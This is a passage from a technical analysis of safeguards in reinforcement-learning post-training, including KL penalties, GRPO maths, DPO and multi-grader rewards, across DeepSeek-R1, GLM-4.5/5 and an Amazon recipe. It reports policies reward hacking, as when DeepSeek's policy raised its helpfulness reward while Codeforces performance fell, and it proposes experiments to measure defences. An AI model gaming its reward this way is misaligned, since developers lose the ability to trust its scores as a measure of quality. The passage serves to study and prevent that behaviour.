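OpenAI's early projects already combined safeguards. OpenAI trained its final summarisation policies with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 and a retrained reward model, and it trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty at every token. Those projects used reinforcement learning only for preference training. Current pipelines also use it to train on checkable answers, so β can differ between stages.

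*DeepSeek-R1* gives the fullest account of KL settings. *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe two generations of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that starts from one of Z.ai's pretrained models and applies supervised fine-tuning, then six stages of reinforcement learning on particular skills, and finally RLHF. In the table, "not stated" means the published description of the stage omits the setting.

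| | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β in reasoning training | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β in preference training | 0.001, if unchanged from the first stage | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reference resets | Every 400 steps | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length of preference training | 400 steps | Not stated | Not stated | 29 iterations |
| Reward-model retraining | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None; a public reward model |
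| Graders for general tasks | Helpfulness or safety model, depending on the prompt | Human-preference model, AI feedback and rules | Two kinds of reward model and rules | One reward model with a length penalty |
| Choice of final checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | Distilled from several earlier checkpoints | Iteration 29 |

The gaps are mostly in preference training, the stage that matters most for adversarial text. Z.ai reports a β for reasoning training, where a program can often check the answer, but not for the stage that uses learned rewards.

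The known preference-training runs are short. DeepSeek's first stage used 32 questions per step, with 16 responses to each. If the second stage kept that batch size, its 400 steps of preference training covered 204,800 responses, some of which were scored by rules. Amazon's run used 768 prompts per iteration with five responses each, or about 111,000 responses by iteration 29. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project ran a million episodes. Modern models may get far more reinforcement learning in total than OpenAI's 2020 model did, but less training against a preference reward model.

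### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

After a first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek sampled responses, kept good ones and used them in a new round of supervised fine-tuning. A second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

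DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. To discourage padding, DeepSeek also made preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall.

The reward model was still exploitable. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* plots a run of roughly 700 steps with this model. The reward rose while performance on Codeforces competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek describes this as a loss of performance on complex reasoning and does not mention gibberish. The 400-step limit is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek worried about overoptimisation, but weak evidence that a longer run would have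 produced broken text.

The KL penalty was probably too weak to have prevented broken text that scored well. DeepSeek trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages the same if every reward is multiplied by 10, so the balance between reward and penalty depends less on the reward model's scale than it does in PPO. The division also limits how much the policy learns from one extreme score. Chang and colleagues calculate that a single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75, whether it beats the failures by 0.1 points or by 1. By the same formula, gibberish that beat them by 26 points would also get 3.75.

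GRPO handles the KL penalty separately. For each response y, it subtracts

β ( u − log u − 1 ), where u = π₀(y) / π(y)

from the objective. Averaged over the policy's responses, the expression in brackets equals the KL divergence from the reference model. Its effect on training is different, though, because the training program holds the sampled responses fixed when it computes the gradient. The derivative of the subtracted term with respect to log π(y) is β(1 − u). If the reference model would almost never write y, then u is close to zero and the penalty pushes against y with a strength of about β. This strength is 0.001 whether the reference model's log-probability is 10 nats lower than the policy's or 200 nats lower. It is negligible next to an advantage of 3.75.

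On fresh samples, the average of these pushes is actually the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction:

average of (1 − u) ∇log π(y) over the policy's responses = −Σ π₀(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π₀ ‖ π)

*RL's Razor* measures this divergence, which hardly changes when the policy sometimes writes gibberish. The result is exact for the first update on a batch and approximate for later ones.

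DeepSeek also loosened two other restraints. It replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps so that the policy could move far from its starting point during long training. If the second stage kept this schedule, a reset would have occurred at step 1,600, 300 steps into preference training. The reset would have returned the KL divergence to zero and made any behaviors the policy had learned from the reward model part of the new reference.

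The first stage used a clipping setting of 10, compared with the common 0.2. A token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as probable, a gain of 2.4 nats, before clipping stopped it from contributing to an update. DeepSeek found that a lower setting discarded the gradients of too many tokens and hurt performance.

Other parts of the recipe are more likely to have kept R1 readable. The preference phase was short, and rule-based rewards for reasoning continued alongside it. The language-consistency reward directly discouraged language mixing, a kind of broken text that the KL penalty had failed to prevent in R1-Zero at the same β. The lower sampling temperature of 0.7 also made the model less likely to sample strange text. It raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of 1/0.7, so a token with odds of 1 to 10,000 against the most likely one falls to about 1 to 500,000.

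DeepSeek did not publish preference-training runs that remove these measures one at a time. R1 is a counterexample to the claim that a strong KL penalty keeps production models readable, but we can't tell from it what replaced the penalty.

### Which developers dropped the penalty

*GLM-4.5* and *GLM-5* both leave the KL penalty out of reasoning training, and *GLM-5* does so to speed up improvement. Ackermann and colleagues report that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the developers of the Kimi models kept it for stability. Lambert notes that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 finished training with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. A model can therefore train for a long time without the penalty and still be usable, at least when the rewards are checkable.

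Checkable and learned rewards overlap somewhat. Z.ai used judge models as well as automatic tests for GLM-5's reasoning tasks, and a policy can exploit a judge model's errors, as Ackermann and colleagues' small policy did with brackets and HTML tags. But Z.ai's judges only marked outcomes correct or incorrect, so gibberish could at best earn the same reward as a correct answer, whereas a preference reward model can score gibberish above a good answer.

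Amazon made a different choice at almost every stage. It set β to zero for reasoning and for most of coding, then raised it to 0.000001 when it doubled the maximum length of coding responses. At that value, a policy 1,000 nats from its reference model loses 0.001 points, so the penalty can have had very little effect.

Amazon used a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 when training on web searches, where a judge model scored the answers. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's text is, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and to 0.94 with it. Of the four recipes, this comparison comes closest to an ablation of β. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the higher entropy produced broken text.

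The search result, in which the same β had a visible effect, is compatible with the calculation for R1. A weak penalty can slow drift that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, because the reward doesn't oppose the penalty there, but it has little effect on text that earns a large advantage. A small β might therefore help prevent accidental noise, such as stray words, while offering little protection against adversarial text.

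Some popular chat models avoided the problem by skipping reinforcement learning against a reward model in their preference training. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant. DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

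Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the loss

−log σ( β log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

where the responses come from a fixed dataset. The policy generates nothing during this training, and no separate reward model scores its text, so it can't discover gibberish that scores well and then learn to repeat it. DPO can still go wrong in other ways. The loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so the probability of both can fall while text outside the dataset becomes more likely.

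These models produce some of the readable text that users see, but they provide little evidence of how well a KL penalty or an ensemble works against adversarial text, because their developers avoided the search that makes such text dangerous.

### Comparing the pipelines

Comparing DeepSeek's helpfulness run with Z.ai's instruction-following training seems to support using several graders. DeepSeek's policy exploited a single helpfulness reward model within about 700 steps. *GLM-4.5* reports about 1,000 steps of instruction-following training without clear evidence of reward hacking. The rewards came from fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model, and Z.ai credits the combination with reducing exploitation.

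Combining rules with a reward model differs from ensembling similar reward models, because a rule that counts paragraphs and a neural network make completely different errors. Text that the network wrongly scores highly may still fail the rule. *GLM-5* applies the same reasoning to two kinds of learned grader, which Z.ai combines with rules. Outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, while generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation, are harder to exploit but noisier.

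The comparison with DeepSeek is weak, however, because the runs differed in much more than their graders. It is easier to verify that a response has three paragraphs, as instructed, than that it is helpful. The policies and batches also differed, and Z.ai does not give a β for this run. "No clear evidence of reward hacking" is also a judgement about training curves rather than a count of broken responses.

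Amazon's experiments show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts with the same public reward model. Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples whose recorded responses were missing, empty or degenerate, which left 75,815 of 112,052. In the released run on the remaining prompts, the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. An outsider comparing two companies' values of β would probably not know that their prompts had this much influence.

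Software can matter as much as data. During GLM-5's reinforcement learning, one program generated responses and another computed the updates. The model used an operation to select which earlier tokens to attend to, and some fast versions of it gave slightly different results each time they ran. With those versions, performance collapsed after a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. A slower, deterministic version fixed the problem. The failed run had no KL penalty, so someone who saw only that run might have blamed the collapse on the missing penalty.

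Model size is another confound. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, while Amazon's model has 106 billion and uses 12 billion. The starting models also had different supervised training, so their initial rates of broken text may have differed.

Developers also choose safeguards in response to the failures they see, which can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose companies with poor reward models stop after 400 steps and companies with good ones train for 4,000. The companies that stopped early could then show more exploitation than the others, even if stopping early helped them all. DeepSeek, for example, adopted its limit after seeing reward hacking.

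### Safeguards outside the usual list

The recipes contain several defences against broken text besides those covered by the five explanations introduced at the start. The most direct is what *GLM-4.5* calls pathology RL. Late in post-training, Z.ai penalised language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in less than 1 percent of outputs, so ordinary training rarely sampled one to penalise. Z.ai therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger them.

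Choosing prompts that often trigger a fault can greatly increase the number of examples in a batch. If 0.5 percent of ordinary responses contain the fault, a batch of 512 has two or three examples. If 20 percent of responses to the selected prompts contain it, the batch has about 102. This method needs no KL penalty, but it works only for faults that developers already know how to find.

Filtering between stages is another defence. When Z.ai sampled training examples from specialised models, it removed repetitive, very short and truncated responses, and used reward models to filter answers to subjective questions. DeepSeek took a stronger measure between its two reinforcement learning stages. It returned to the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them selected from an earlier checkpoint's responses. The checkpoint's odd behaviours could reach the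 new model only through text that passed the selection. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method also restarted from an earlier model, though they changed the reward model each time.

GLM-5's final stage brings KL divergence back in another form. Z.ai takes checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and trains the final policy to match them on prompts from each teacher's own training. For each token the policy writes, the advantage is

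log π(token under the teacher) − log π(token under the policy)

Averaged over the policy's own text, this is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. The stage therefore has no separate reward to exploit, and the policy learns to stay close to earlier checkpoints. This should remove strange text that no teacher would write. But if a teacher had already learned to write gibberish on some prompts, the final policy would copy the gibberish.

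A developer can therefore report a β of zero for one stage and still use KL divergence heavily in a later one. Knowing whether a company "uses a KL penalty" is not enough to explain how its model turned out.

Amazon's team also relied less on human reading to choose checkpoints than one might expect. It took its coding checkpoint from the step where a programming benchmark peaked, and its supervised checkpoint from a point where test scores had levelled off.

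### When one safeguard can replace another

Even perfect records would be hard to interpret, because a safeguard's effect depends on which other safeguards are present. The table shows the percentage of responses that are gibberish in two invented cases with safeguards A and B.

| Safeguards in use | A and B can replace each other | A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 1% | 19% |
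| B only | 1% | 19% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first case, if a developer with both safeguards removes A, the gibberish rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points, but if a developer with no safeguards adds A, the rate falls by 19 points. Both measurements are correct, yet the first developer might conclude that A is almost useless and the second that it provides nearly all the protection.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each safeguard's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. Whichever of A and B is added first gets credit for 19 points, and the other gets the remaining 0.5. Each therefore averages (19 + 0.5)/2 = 9.75 points, and together they account for the full reduction of 19.5.

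This division splits the credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to what a developer should do. In the second case, adding one safeguard alone helps by only 1 point, while removing one from the pair lowers the result by 18.5. Each safeguard's Shapley value is again 9.75 points. A developer who relied on that value would treat the two cases alike, although dropping A would be a small loss in the first and a large loss in the second.

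The overlap is clearer in proportional terms. In the first case, each safeguard alone cuts gibberish to a twentieth of its original rate. If the two worked independently, together they would cut it to one four-hundredth of the original, for a rate of 0.05 percent. The actual rate is 0.5 percent, ten times higher, because half of the gibberish that gets past one safeguard also gets past the other, when only a twentieth would if they were independent.

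Some real safeguards can probably replace each other, while others depend on each other. A short run and a strong KL penalty are largely interchangeable, since both keep the policy near its starting point. Coste and colleagues' ensemble and their weak KL penalty came closer to depending on each other, because neither prevented overoptimisation alone. If a company drops the KL penalty and sees no change, it can conclude only that its other safeguards were enough for that run. The penalty may still matter in other runs, such as one ten times as long.

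### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this with a factorial experiment, training policies under every combination of the five safeguards and counting degenerate responses directly. Covering all 32 combinations would take only eight training configurations, because the researchers could train long policies with and without each of a KL penalty, reward-model retraining and an ensemble. They could then study limited training by examining checkpoints saved along the way, and human selection by asking reviewers to choose among those checkpoints.

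Each configuration would need several random seeds because runs with identical settings can end very differently, as Zhong's self-rating experiment showed. Ten seeds per configuration would mean 80 runs. Amazon's preference stage used nine machines with eight GPUs each, so 80 similar runs would be a substantial but not unrealistic project for a large developer.

For the test to be fair, runs without retraining should get the same number of extra comparisons, on the original policy's responses, so that the amount of data doesn't differ. Learning rate, clipping, temperature and prompts should be the same in every run. It would also be worth testing several values of β, because a penalty that seems useless may just be too small.

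The researchers should first search the reward model for high-scoring gibberish, to confirm there is something to exploit. They should then train the unprotected policies long enough for at least some to fail, because they can't compare the safeguards if no configuration produces degenerate text.

Counting would take fairly little work when gibberish is common. Distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent with 80 percent reliability would take about 4,700 responses per configuration if the responses were independent, and variation between runs would raise that number. At rates near one in 100,000, programs would have to screen millions of responses, and people would read the flagged ones along with a random sample of the rest to estimate what the programs missed. People who did not select the checkpoints should do the final count, using new responses.

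The researchers should also record the reward model's score for every broken response. A high score would suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, while a low one would suggest noise left over from earlier training. They should publish the number of failed runs as well as the average rate, because an average of 10% could mean that one policy in ten always writes gibberish or that all ten write it a tenth of the time, and these are different problems. If even the unprotected policies stayed readable through very long runs against an exploitable reward model, none of the five safeguards would be necessary in that setting, probably because training had no rewarded path from ordinary text to gibberish.
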